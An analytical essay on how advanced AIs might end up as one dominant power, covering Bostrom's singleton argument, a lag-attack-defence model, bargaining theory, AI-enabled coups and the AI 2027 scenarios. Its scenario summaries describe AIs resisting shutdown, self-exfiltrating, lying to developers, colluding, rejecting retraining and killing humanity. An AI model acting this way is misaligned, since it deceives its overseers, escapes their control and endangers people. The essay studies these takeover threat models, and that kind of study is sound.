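The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom suggests that it may have had a decisive military advantage, or could have achieved one. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated attacking the Soviet Union, or threatening to, before it could build its own bomb.

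In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would have given up their vetoes on the subject. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted by its opponents. Bostrom treats this kind of agreement as a possible route to a strong international government. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on his chapter, describes the result as a world government with the United States at its centre, which is closer to what Stalin feared.

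The United States may not have had an advantage to use. A participant in the 2014 discussion observed that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have crippled it.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people with a decisive advantage might not use it. They may have moral rules against conquest, or be unsure what will happen afterwards, since successful revolutions often disappoint the people who started them. They may also expect to lose too much in the war itself. And most states would not risk all their territory for a 10 per cent chance of having ten times as much, because they value what they have more than what they might gain.

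An AI might see that gamble differently. If it valued every square kilometre equally, it would be indifferent at a probability of 10 per cent and would accept at 11 per cent. Bostrom also expects a superintelligence to be less confused about the consequences. He thinks better technology could make conquest much easier, and imagines a country that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or could persuade their populations to lay down their weapons.

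He concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would be more likely to use that lead than past human powers were. This depends a lot on the AI's goals. An AI that wanted only to preserve a particular wetland, and already controlled it securely, would gain nothing from a risky attempt to control the rest of the planet.

### The lag-attack-defence model

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft posted for comment, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to state more precisely how much a lead matters. They consider AGIs that plan strategically and seek power. The first AGI able to plan an attack, the leader, tries to disable its rival, the laggard. The laggard tries to complete a defence before that happens.

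For Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, takeoff ends when an AI is acting on its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days, and the power-station AI starts on day 0 and the wetland AI on day 60. An attack takes six days to prepare and a defence takes three. The power-station AI can attack on day 106, but the wetland AI can't defend itself until day 163, so the power-station AI wins.

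In general, the leader wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time.

The laggard's defence must therefore take less time to prepare than the leader's attack, by at least the length of the lag. If either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, the leader wins regardless of the other.

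Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat each one as normally distributed (following a bell curve around its mean). They give two numerical cases, shown here in days, with standard deviations (a measure of spread) in brackets.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Mean of lag + defence − attack | Probability of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | Nearly 1 |
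| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | About 0.003 |

With a lag of 15 days, the laggard finishes its defence on average 12 days before the attack is ready. If the three times vary independently, the standard deviation of that gap is about 4.4 days, so the leader would very rarely have its attack ready in time. But if the mean attack time fell from 30 days to 18, the leader's chance would rise to one half. These numbers only illustrate the model. Using it to forecast a unipolar outcome would first require forecasting how long attacks, defences and lags will be.

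Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think attacks are quite likely to be quicker than defences. Their main example is cyberattack. Suppose a computer system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one. The defender will be safe only if both find the same flaw, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening. If the defender can find and fix 90 of the flaws, an attacker who finds one at random will fail nine times out of ten. More investment by both sides can therefore shift the balance towards defence. The lag between one developer and the next may also become shorter as more developers build AGIs.

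The model conflicts with Bostrom's example of the year-long transition. He thought a leader would benefit if progress started slowly and then sped up, because the gap in ability would widen. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the size of that gap doesn't matter, only whether an attack comes in time. They acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff would matter if an AI's chance of winning depended on how much more capable it was than its rival. Such a dependence seems likely in any conflict that lasts longer than a single cyberattack.

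In this model, an outcome is "unipolar" only if the leader has permanently disabled its rivals. If the power-station AI could destroy the wetland AI at any time but had other priorities, the outcome would count as multipolar, even though the wetland AI would survive only because the power-station AI let it. If the two AIs merged peacefully, the outcome would also be multipolar on a strict reading of the model, since neither attacked. An AI that had disabled every other AI might still have to deal with human armies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a war between AIs and people would be more like a conventional war and would need a different model.

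### Doubt about who is ahead

An AI that could attack in time might still decide not to. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model so that each AI compares the expected utility of its options. If *p* is the leader's estimate of its chance of winning, it attacks when

*p* × (value of victory) + (1 − *p*) × (value of a failed attack) > value of not attacking.

Suppose victory is worth 100 to the power-station AI and leaving the wetland AI alone is worth 60. If a failed attack is worth nothing, because other AIs would retaliate or stop trading with it, the power-station AI attacks only when its chance of success, *p*, is above 0.6. If a failed attack is still worth 50, it attacks when *p* is above 0.2. If a failed attack is worth 60, the same as peace, it attacks whenever it has any chance of success.

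Attacking becomes less attractive if neither AI knows which is ahead. Suppose the laggard is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. The leader's attack would succeed because it would be ready on day 30, before the laggard's defence on day 35. The laggard's attack would not be ready until day 45, but the leader could have a defence by day 20. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard therefore has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning by attacking if its rival defends. Its rival may also be about to attack, and being destroyed for lack of a defence is much worse than launching an attack that fails.

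Having more rivals also favours defence, because the leader must beat all of them to get a unipolar outcome and must divide its resources between the attacks. Each AI would also face more potential attackers. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of beating each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, its chance of beating all ten would be only about 35 per cent. However, the results would not be independent if the rivals ran on similar software, since one undiscovered flaw might let the leader disable them all.

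The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is much more pessimistic about a world with many AGIs. It argues that once self-improving AGIs are widespread, whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding and becoming more intelligent. The disagreement depends largely on how long a defence lasts. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a completed defence protects an AI from every later attack. But if an attacker can hide for a year and keep improving, a defence that works today may be useless when the attack comes.

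### Why AIs might fight when they could bargain

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that AIs will not avoid conflict by bargaining, although both sides would usually gain from a bargain. Suppose the power-station AI has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war for river valleys worth 100, and the war would cost each side 10. The power-station AI can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting, and the wetland AI can expect 30 − 10 = 20. Both would do better than by fighting if they agreed on any division that gives the power-station AI between 60 and 80 and the wetland AI the rest.

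Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend their assumption with James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, which gives two reasons why rational opponents may fight. They may have private information that they have an incentive to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to an agreement.

If the wetland AI wrongly believes the power-station AI has only a 40 per cent chance of winning, it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and won't accept less. The power-station AI won't accept less than 60, so there isn't enough to satisfy both and they fight. The power-station AI could say how strong it is, but a weaker AI would make the same claim, so the wetland AI has no reason to believe it.

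Now suppose both AIs know the true odds and agree on a division of 70 to 30. A year later, the power-station AI has grown, and its chance of winning has risen to 95 per cent. War is now worth 85 to it, so it has an incentive to break the agreement. The wetland AI could have foreseen this and fought while it still had a reasonable chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a leader's chance of winning would probably stay the same or increase with time. Any resources the trailing AI handed over to keep the peace could also make a later attack more tempting.

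According to one argument, a laggard has no reason to make concessions unless the AIs have been specifically designed to tell the truth and keep their promises, in which case they don't maximise expected utility. But selfish agents can sometimes make binding agreements, as Tennenholtz's programs do. AIs might also prove how strong they are through an agreed check, or solve the commitment problem by transferring their resources in instalments to a successor they build together.

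But these methods depend on verification, which takes time, and an AI that will be ready to attack in six days may not want to spend them on inspections. Fearon's reasons don't make war between AIs inevitable, but we can't safely assume that greater intelligence would remove them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves allow that large gains from trade might persuade a leader to keep an agreement.

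In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same two explanations to conflict between AIs and people. He argues that each side could easily misjudge the other, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and AIs and people analyse information differently. Some of these problems might be smaller between two AIs, particularly if they were built in similar ways.

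A successful bargain doesn't always prevent dominance. When the power-station AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the wetland AI expects 5 − 10 = −5 from a war, so it would do better to surrender everything without a fight. If the surrender left it unable to challenge the power-station AI again, the power-station AI would dominate it even though the two had avoided a war.

### One country ahead of the rest

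The dominant actor could also be a state with much better AI than any other, and it might not have to attack anyone. Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and AI makes its economy grow by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It would produce half of all output in just under five years and 90 per cent in about 14. It could reach that share through investment and trade alone, so a model that includes only attacks would leave out this route to dominance.

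Growth like this would make the country by far the strongest, but others might still be able to resist. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even artificial superintelligence (ASI) would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. The attacker would have to neutralise its rivals' weapons before those rivals noticed and responded. Countries can also protect their nuclear command systems from cyberattack by keeping them physically separate from other networks.

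A slower takeoff would give rivals more warning. IAPS expects China would probably have time to notice and respond if takeoff lasted months to years. An unexpected breakthrough could catch China unprepared, but IAPS thinks this would be surprising because AI progress has been fairly steady.

In a podcast episode on the subject, Rodriguez and her guests were somewhat more worried about cyberattacks. AI-targeted strikes can't reach command bunkers 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be vulnerable. Still, a country can't test a first strike on its real target, so it would struggle to be confident that the attack would work. Even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would be an enormous gamble, because an enemy with 1,000 warheads could have 50 left.

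Nuclear weapons might allow a country with a tiny share of the world economy to refuse orders from a country with almost all the rest. The richer country would be dominant only if it could also reliably disarm its rivals or defend itself against them. It would have a lot of money and talent to spend on doing so, so deterrence that works against a country twice as rich might not work against one a hundred times as rich.

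### Small groups that seize power with AI

A much smaller group could also become dominant. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could help a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. It focuses on AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. According to the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

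*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators currently rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can stop a coup if enough of them refuse to cooperate. If AI systems did these jobs, whoever controlled the systems would no longer need those people's consent.

The report identifies three risk factors. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to them personally. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, for example by training an army's AI to obey a particular executive when it receives a certain signal. A small group could also have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities, such as an AI far better at hacking than anything its opponents have.

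Tom Davidson discussed AI-enabled coups in two 2025 podcast interviews, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* and Wiblin's *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*. The Wiblin interview covered three ways a coup might happen. Plotters could take control of the existing armed forces, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. An elected leader might never need to use force, so it could be hard to say exactly when democracy had ended.

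A coup gives its leaders control of one country, so they would create a singleton only if that country dominated all others or later came to do so. But the AI that gave a country a decisive lead over others might also help a few people take over its government.

Even if we know that a country is dominant, we may not know who controls it. Bostrom uses the Manhattan Project to show the difference between building a powerful technology and controlling it. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the military, which answered to the government, which answered to American voters, who made up about a tenth of the world's adults at the time. In the 2014 discussion of his book, KatjaGrace noted that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with nuclear weapons, but any small group involved would have found it hard to do the same.

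Divisions inside a group can also stop it from using its advantage. Bostrom imagines 100 people in a position to seize power. A majority of 60 could exclude the other 40, but then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Because nobody can be sure of ending up among the winners, all 100 have a reason to respect the existing rules.

Bostrom thinks a single unified AI would not have this problem. A collection of AI copies might have it if their goals had drifted apart. But a human leader might avoid it by replacing the other 99 people with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The risk factors in the coup report would therefore make seizing power easier and remove one of Bostrom's reasons for expecting people not to try.

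The leader would then depend on the AI systems instead of on colleagues. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AIs to take power, because they would have to trust the AIs and couldn't easily use other people to control them. If the AIs were only pretending to be loyal, a successful coup would put them in power instead of the leader.

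## Mixed cases, and how one outcome can turn into another

Many writers sort AI futures into those with one power at the top and those with several. The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) does this and puts *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in the first group. In the post's summary, the leading AI either takes over the world or "merges and forms a coalition" with its strongest Chinese rival. A takeover, a merger and a coalition would differ greatly in who has a say afterwards. *AI 2027* and a later variation on it are detailed enough to apply the five test questions to both.

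### A "corporate merger" between two AIs

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variation on *AI 2027* by the same forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In it, three American companies compete closely, and an AI called Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 has developed long-term goals opposed to those of its makers and expects them to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, an AI at the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, has secret aims of its own. It contacts the stolen copy, and the two agree to cooperate.

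Each AI would do best by cooperating while that was useful and then betraying the other. To prevent betrayal, they form what the scenario compares to a "corporate merger". Hundreds of thousands of running copies of both AIs work throughout DeepCent as one interdependent entity, and neither AI can seize power without the other. Deep-1 learns so much from Agent-4 that DeepCent renames it Deep-2.

The American government soon orders Agent-4's shutdown, and DeepCent freezes its own copies as a precaution. Before the freeze, Agent-4 smuggles itself out to data centres around the world, and more than a dozen countries later agree to run it. Deep-2 stays at DeepCent and keeps helping Agent-4 in secret. If the two had merged in the strict sense, neither would have existed separately to do any of this.

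In December, the two AIs negotiate over the future of outer space, and Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of it while Agent-4 gets 25. The ratio alone doesn't rule out a merger, since a merged agent might also have devoted twice as much space to one founder's goals as to the other's. But Deep-2 gets more because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far stronger than any country running Agent-4. A merger would have fixed the weights in October, when the two AIs joined forces and none of those countries was running Agent-4 yet. The shares instead depend on how strong each AI has become by December, so the "corporate merger" was really tight coordination.

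When two companies merge, one company's AI may simply replace the other's. In the story, two of the American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, merge. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40 per cent of the combined company and its chief executive becomes president, but the new company keeps Elaris's AI, Elara-3, as its only flagship model. Nothing in the story suggests that the goals of NeuroMorph's displaced AI have any influence on Elara-3.

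### What kind of agent Consensus-1 is

By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have gained access to weapons in many countries, but they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. They also expect Elara-3, which is loyal to its American developers, to overtake them soon. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it wants to avoid the deaths and prefers a smaller share of the universe to a gamble on all of it. The three AIs therefore agree that Elara-3 will get the remaining 25 per cent of space on behalf of the United States and its allies, and that the other two will leave Earth to it.

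They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, along with a public arms control treaty between governments. It runs on special chips that can't run anything else, and making enough of them takes most of 2028. By the end of that year, Consensus-1 runs on the majority of the world's AI chips.

The three AIs that built Consensus-1 still exist, have their own goals, and expect to pursue them in their own parts of space, so Consensus-1 isn't a merged agent. It looks more like a treaty body, since it applies terms its members negotiated. But a treaty body is usually weaker than its most powerful members, who can ignore it or leave. If chips are a fair measure of strength, Consensus-1 is stronger than all its members together, because it runs on most of the chips.

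Consensus-1 is therefore a ruler created by consent, with a narrow job. The AI Futures Project compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbours won't steal from them. Consensus-1 also closely fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since his examples of effective control include allocating territory.

Only some of the parties that Consensus-1 rules over have given informed consent. The three AIs and the White House know about the division of space. The other governments think they are signing an arms control treaty, and the Chinese leadership later loses power because its own AI has betrayed it. The AIs also take a risk by consenting, because they are only fairly certain that they have built the deal into Consensus-1's goals.

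A forum reader objected that "ownership" is an odd idea when AIs are dividing up the universe. Another replied that it would mean what it always has, the ability to use something and keep others away from it, and that Consensus-1's robot police would provide this. If so, Agent-4's 25 per cent depends entirely on Consensus-1's willingness to defend it.

### The two versions in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project borrowed the name Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, where Kokotajlo and colleagues use it for two rather different AIs. In one of the story's two endings, the race between the United States and China continues. Each country's most advanced AI has secret goals, and the two AIs propose a peace deal in which they will be replaced by a single successor that wants both countries to flourish. The humans monitor the replacement carefully, but the AIs have designed the successor to pursue a compromise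 between their own goals. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone. This Consensus-1 is merged because one agent has replaced two, and dominant because nobody can oppose it.

In the ending where the United States slows down, the American AI, Safer-4, is loyal to its makers, and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is not. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They then design a Consensus-1 whose overriding purpose is to enforce this treaty. DeepCent-2 helps bring down the Chinese government in 2030, so it evidently still exists and acts for itself. This Consensus-1 rules by consent, like its namesake in the 2026 scenario.

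An appendix to *AI 2027* says a jointly built AI could either carry out a compromise between the parties' interests or always obey the treaty they agreed, and treats these designs as versions of one mechanism. They would behave differently whenever something unforeseen happened. Suppose a region in DeepCent-2's share turns out to be worth 2 to DeepCent-2 and 10 to Safer-4. A merged agent that gave both AIs' goals equal weight would use the region for Safer-4's purposes without compensating DeepCent-2. A treaty enforcer would leave it with DeepCent-2 until Safer-4 offered something in exchange.

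These scenarios are useful as worked examples, but they are weak evidence that AIs would really build an enforcer, however often one appears in them. The 2026 scenario's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He couldn't tell whether this reflected a real feature of the world or his own lack of imagination. He also chose the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model than a world war. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, thought the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, and suggested that the United States might have refused to negotiate and won everything.

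### Three players and one prize

The scenario's three AIs reach a deal without any two turning on the third. A simple model from game theory shows why that is difficult. Players A, B and C can share a prize of 1, and any two of them can take all of it. However they divide the prize, some pair could both get more by excluding the third player, as with the three AIs that divided nine valleys by majority vote.

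To prove it, call the players' shares *a*, *b* and *c*, which add up to 1. At least one player must get something. If A does, then B and C have only 1 − *a* between them. They could join forces, take the whole prize and each gain *a*/2. The same argument works if B or C has the positive share, so whatever the division, some pair can overturn it.

Suppose A and B ally and take half each. C, who has nothing, offers B 0.6 and would keep 0.4. If B accepts, A has nothing and can offer C an even split. C gains 0.1 by accepting, and B ends up with nothing.

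A far-sighted B might therefore refuse C's offer. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who analysed this game in the 1940s, singled out the three arrangements in which two players take half each. No pair would move from one of these to another, because one of the two would gain nothing. Any other division leaves at least two players with less than half, and both would gain by splitting the prize evenly. So an alliance of two could last without an enforcer, but only while each member expects to end up worse off by leaving.

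A and B can end the bargaining by merging irrevocably. Suppose their successor controls everything they both had and divides the prize evenly between their goals. C can no longer win B over by offering it 0.6, because B no longer exists. As long as the successor stays stronger than C, it can keep the whole prize and stop C from ever challenging it. The voluntary merger of A and B has then left C dominated without any attack.

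This works only if strength comes from resources that a successor can inherit. If the players decided who got the prize by voting, with one vote per agent, the pair would lose its majority by merging, because it would then have one vote to C's one.

Before anyone has merged, the players have a reason to hurry. If each pair is equally likely to merge first, every player has a two-thirds chance of getting half the prize, or a third of it on average. A cautious player would prefer that all three build a successor that divides the prize equally, because each would then get a third for certain. But until all three are committed, any two can still get half each by leaving the other player out.

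The 2026 scenario isn't exactly a majority game, because Agent-4 and Deep-2 together would probably lose to Elara-3 and the United States. If any two of the AIs could have overpowered the third, the division of 50, 25 and 25 would have been fragile, because Agent-4 and Elara-3 could each have doubled their share by cutting out Deep-2.

### Companies that are dominant together

Under European Union competition law, separate firms can be dominant as a group, which lawyers call collective dominance. The treaty rule against abusing a dominant position allows for this because it applies to "one or more undertakings".

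In the leading case, the European Commission blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying its competitor First Choice in 1999. The purchase would have left three large firms with about four-fifths of the British market for short-haul package holidays. The Commission thought that each of them would then find it profitable to offer fewer holidays, which would raise prices even without an agreement between them.

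In *Airtours v Commission* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the decision because the Commission had not proved its case. The court set out three conditions for collective dominance of this kind:

1. Each firm must be able to see what the others are doing well enough to know whether they are following the common policy.
2. The firms must have a lasting incentive not to depart from it, which requires some way of retaliating against a firm that does.
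3. Competitors and customers must not be able to undo the policy's results.

Monitoring and retaliation keep the members cooperating, much as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The condition about competitors and customers concerns the group's power over everyone else. A group that meets all three conditions is therefore both tightly coordinated and dominant over outsiders. If the power-station AI and the wetland AI together controlled nine-tenths of the world's computers and met these conditions, the remaining AIs might be no freer than if the two had merged.

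Collective dominance can end without any outsider growing stronger if just one member stops coordinating. A merger removes that weakness. In 2007, Airtours, by then renamed MyTravel, merged with Thomas Cook, and First Choice merged with the tourism business of Thomson's owner. Four firms became two, and the former rivals inside each one no longer had to watch each other.

Competition lawyers also use "dominance" in a much weaker sense than writers on singletons do. A dominant company can largely ignore its competitors and customers when it sets prices, but unlike Consensus-1, it can still be fined by a court.

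### The test questions applied

The table gives the answers for each case. The answers about Consensus-1 apply once it runs on most chips.

| Case | Separate sets of goals | Can a member exit? | Who settles disputes? | Can outsiders resist? | If relative power shifts | Closest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 and Deep-2 | Two | Yes, but neither can win alone | The two AIs, by bargaining | Yes | They bargain again | Tight coordination |
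| Consensus-1, 2026 scenario | Three, besides the enforcer's own | No | Consensus-1, under the treaty | Probably not | Shares stay fixed | Dominance by consent |
| Consensus-1, *AI 2027*, race continues | One in place of two | No | Consensus-1, by its own ranking | No | Nothing between the former AIs | Merger and dominance |
| Consensus-1, *AI 2027*, slowdown | Two, besides the enforcer's own | No | Consensus-1, under the treaty | Probably not | Shares stay fixed | Dominance by consent |
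| Majority game, allied pair | Two | Yes | The pair, by bargaining | Yes, by bidding for a member | The pair may break up | Tight coordination |
| Majority game, merged pair | One in place of two | No | The successor | No, while it stays stronger | Nothing between the former players | Merger and dominance |
| Collectively dominant firms | One per firm | Yes, but the others may retaliate | Nobody; each firm judges for itself | Not enough to undo the policy | Coordination may collapse | Tight coordination, with limited dominance |

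The answers change with time, so looking at a single moment can mislead. In early 2028, when hardly any of the special chips exist, the 2026 scenario has only a treaty that could break down at any moment, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 are still prepared to return to their takeover plan. A year later, the same agreement is in place, but there is now a ruler.

### From a treaty to a jointly built AI

In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on worlds with several powers, Bostrom discusses "unification by treaty", in which AIs or the groups behind them agree to solve their common problems together. They could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at the best overall pace, and test new AI designs thoroughly before using them. They could also guarantee everyone a basic standard of living and protect digital minds from abuse. Bostrom thought such a treaty might produce a singleton almost immediately, even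 if there were several powers just after superintelligence arrived.

Bostrom expected advanced AI to make monitoring and enforcement much easier, but he was less sure about bargaining, because AIs might race to commit to unfair demands. The others could protect themselves by committing beforehand to refuse such demands, but this too favors whoever commits first. He hoped that a shared idea of fairness would give the parties an obvious point to settle on. If they never agreed, they might fight until one coalition won and formed a singleton, or they might fight indefinitely.

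A treaty leads to a singleton in the strict sense only if its members lose the power to leave and become rivals. In the 2026 scenario, one reason they might accept this is that a trustworthy joint AI looks much less burdensome than the way the treaty is first enforced. Until the new chips are ready, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. The economy suffers badly, and the search for hidden data centres and laboratories requires mass surveillance.

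Suppose cooperation is worth 100 a year to one party. If inspections cost it 20 a year, the treaty is worth 80. Suppose also that a joint AI would need no inspections but would have a 10 per cent chance of being built with the wrong goals, which would destroy all the value. The joint AI would be worth 90 on average, so the party should prefer it to the treaty. If inspections cost only 3, the treaty is worth 97 and the party should keep it.

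The treaty could also collapse. A treaty with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year will more likely than not collapse within 14 years, whereas most of the risk of building the joint AI badly comes at the start. So the more a party cares about the distant future, the more attractive the joint AI becomes.

The parties may also wait too long. Bostrom points out that even a stable world of several superintelligent powers could go through a second technological transition, large enough to give one of them a decisive advantage. The others would then have nothing left to bargain with. In the 2026 scenario, the AIs can't rely on their balance of power because Elara-3 could become superintelligent and easily defeat the other two. There is a smaller chance that the other two could develop decisive weapons first.

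### From enforcer to ruler

An enforcer can defend a treaty without being stronger than all the members combined. Suppose three AIs have 20 units of strength each and their enforcer has 30. The enforcer can stop any one of them alone, and any two if the third helps, since 50 beats 40. But if all three want to remove it, they have 60 against its 30. At any strength between 20 and 60, the enforcer can defend the treaty with the help of loyal members, but the members can still remove it if they all agree. Above 60, they can't remove it even by acting together.

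By this measure, Consensus-1 goes from enforcer to ruler at about the time it takes over most of the chips. However, in the 2026 scenario, countries keep nuclear weapons whose control systems neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 has been able to break into. Members that controlled such weapons might still be able to threaten an enforcer that had most of the chips.

The members gradually lose their chance to back out as they replace their chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a side that defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. It would have to fight the converted 30 per cent of its own infrastructure as well as everything its opponent has. If each side began with 100 units, the defector would have 70 and face 130.

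The stronger a side is, the later it can back out of the treaty. At one point in *AI 2027*, the leading American company has five times its Chinese rival's computing power. If the company had 500 units and 30 per cent were converted, it would have 350 left and face 250, made up of the 150 converted units and its rival's 100. At 40 per cent, the two sides would be equal. Once half of its infrastructure has been converted, even an overwhelmingly strong side can't win, because the converted half alone matches what it has left. These sums assume that strength is proportional to infrastructure and that every converted chip defends the treaty.

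An enforcer may also gain power without gaining chips, because no treaty covers every case. The agreement dividing space might not cover a new energy source on a boundary, or a new AI that one member has created. If Consensus-1 decides such questions and nobody can overrule it, it makes the rules as well as enforcing them.

In *AI 2027*, the enforcer, Consensus-1, puts the treaty above all later orders and attempts at retraining. This stops either side from corrupting it, but may also stop both sides from correcting a mistake together. The members could keep some control by letting the enforcer accept any change they all approve, but a strong member might then threaten a weak one until it agreed.

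### From ruler to absorber

A dominant AI that tolerates separate agents may later retrain them to share its goals, or replace them with copies of itself, so that it no longer needs to monitor them. Only one set of goals would then remain. From the outside, this could look like a merger, but the absorbed agents' goals would count only as much as the dominant AI chose.

The boundary between merger and conquest isn't sharp, because a merger on bad terms can have the same result as a conquest. In the earlier example, a successor that weighted A's goals at 0.71 and B's at 0.29 chose the option that was worth nothing to B. If B accepted those weights because A would otherwise have attacked, the merger differs from a conquest only in the wording of the agreement.

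Absorption can begin as an alliance. In the 2026 scenario, the United States offers other countries part of its computing power and access to Elara-3 if they let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies also get votes on a few of the most important decisions, including any that might give the United States a decisive advantage, but the Americans decide most matters alone. Countries that accept the offer have no guarantee of access to later, better AIs. A country that had reorganised its economy around Elara-3 would find it increasingly expensive to leave. Decades later, the world's countries join a government led by the United States.

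In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, Consensus-1 has no such use for humanity. At first, it lets people keep their governments and gives them a generous income, because waiting makes its success more certain. For about a year, most people believe it is on their side. It then kills them when they get in the way of its factories, and scans the victims' brains for possible study or revival. How a ruler treats its subjects while it still has a reason to be careful is poor evidence of what it will do later.

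An enforcer with a fixed purpose has less reason to absorb anyone. If Consensus-1 cares only about the treaty, it gains nothing by rewriting Agent-4's goals, unless it decides this is the surest way to prevent a breach. The members could rule this out in the treaty, but they would have to think of it before they gave up their power to object.

### How one agent could become several again

*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Palladium, argues that the singleton hypothesis assumes power and thought can be fully organised into one stable, unified agency, and that without this unity a singleton would not be stable even on a single planet. The objection is most serious for a merged agent, which is supposed to have one set of goals throughout. An alliance isn't supposed to have that unity, and Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to contain many agents who disagree.

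A large AI could lose the ability to act as one agent even if its goals stayed the same. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, half a million copies of Agent-4 share a memory until their developers lock it. The copies still have the same goals, but they can now communicate only through ordinary messages that the developers can read. When the developers isolate several copies and question them about their past research, the copies give the same simple excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but they contradict each other when they lie about the details.

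A merged agent might also split into groups with different goals. Suppose the successor of the power-station AI and the wetland AI assigns one set of copies to build dams and another to restore marshes. If it trains each set according to that set's own results, the builders may come to value dams for their own sake. The two sets could then compete for money and land much as the original AIs did. The successor could prevent this by resetting the copies often, as Shulman proposed for his superorganisms, though the copies would lose some of what they had learned.

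Distance makes all of this harder to prevent. The nearest star system is about four light years away, and *AI 2027* puts the edge of the galaxy at 25,000. If Deep-2 broke the agreement at that edge, a Consensus-1 based on Earth wouldn't find out for 25,000 years, and its response would take at least as long again. Consensus-1 would have to send a copy of itself with every expedition and let each copy decide what counts as a breach. The copies would begin with the same goals, but if one copy changed, the others could do nothing about it for thousands of years.

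The universe is also expanding, so signals sent from here today will never reach some distant galaxies. If Agent-4, Deep-2 and the humans with Elara-3 eventually settled regions that expansion had put out of contact with each other, each region could have its own singleton under Bostrom's definition. The treaty would then no longer have a single enforcer, even though nobody had broken it.

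## How the case for and against consolidation changes with the outcome meant

Most of the main arguments about whether many AIs will end up as one power have premises that support or oppose only one of merger, tight coordination and dominance. So some arguments that seem to contradict each other are compatible.

### Binding deals

The clearest disagreement is over what happens if AIs can make binding agreements. Dai thought such agreements would lead towards a singleton, because merging spares AIs the continual bargaining and inspection that trade requires.

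Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that bargaining would "tend to favor a multipolar outcome". Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A leading AI attacks if it expects more from attacking than from leaving its rival alone.
2. If agreements hold, trading with a rival may be worth more than defeating it.
3. A rival that nobody attacks survives.
4. Bargaining therefore makes it more likely that several AIs will last.

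Both arguments can be right, because Dai is describing a merger and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are describing the absence of conquest. Suppose two AIs have a probability *q* of being able to make a binding deal. If they can't, one conquers the other with probability *w*. If they can, neither attacks, and the deal they make is a merger with probability *m*. The chance that they end up as a single power is then

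(1 − *q*) × *w* + *q* × *m*.

The chance of conquest is (1 − *q*) × *w*, so it always falls as bargaining improves. But the chance of a single power rises if *m* is greater than *w*. Suppose *w* is 0.6 and bargaining goes from never succeeding to always succeeding. If nine deals in ten are mergers, the chance of a single power rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If only one deal in five is a merger, it falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Dai gives a reason to think *m* is high, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't discuss.

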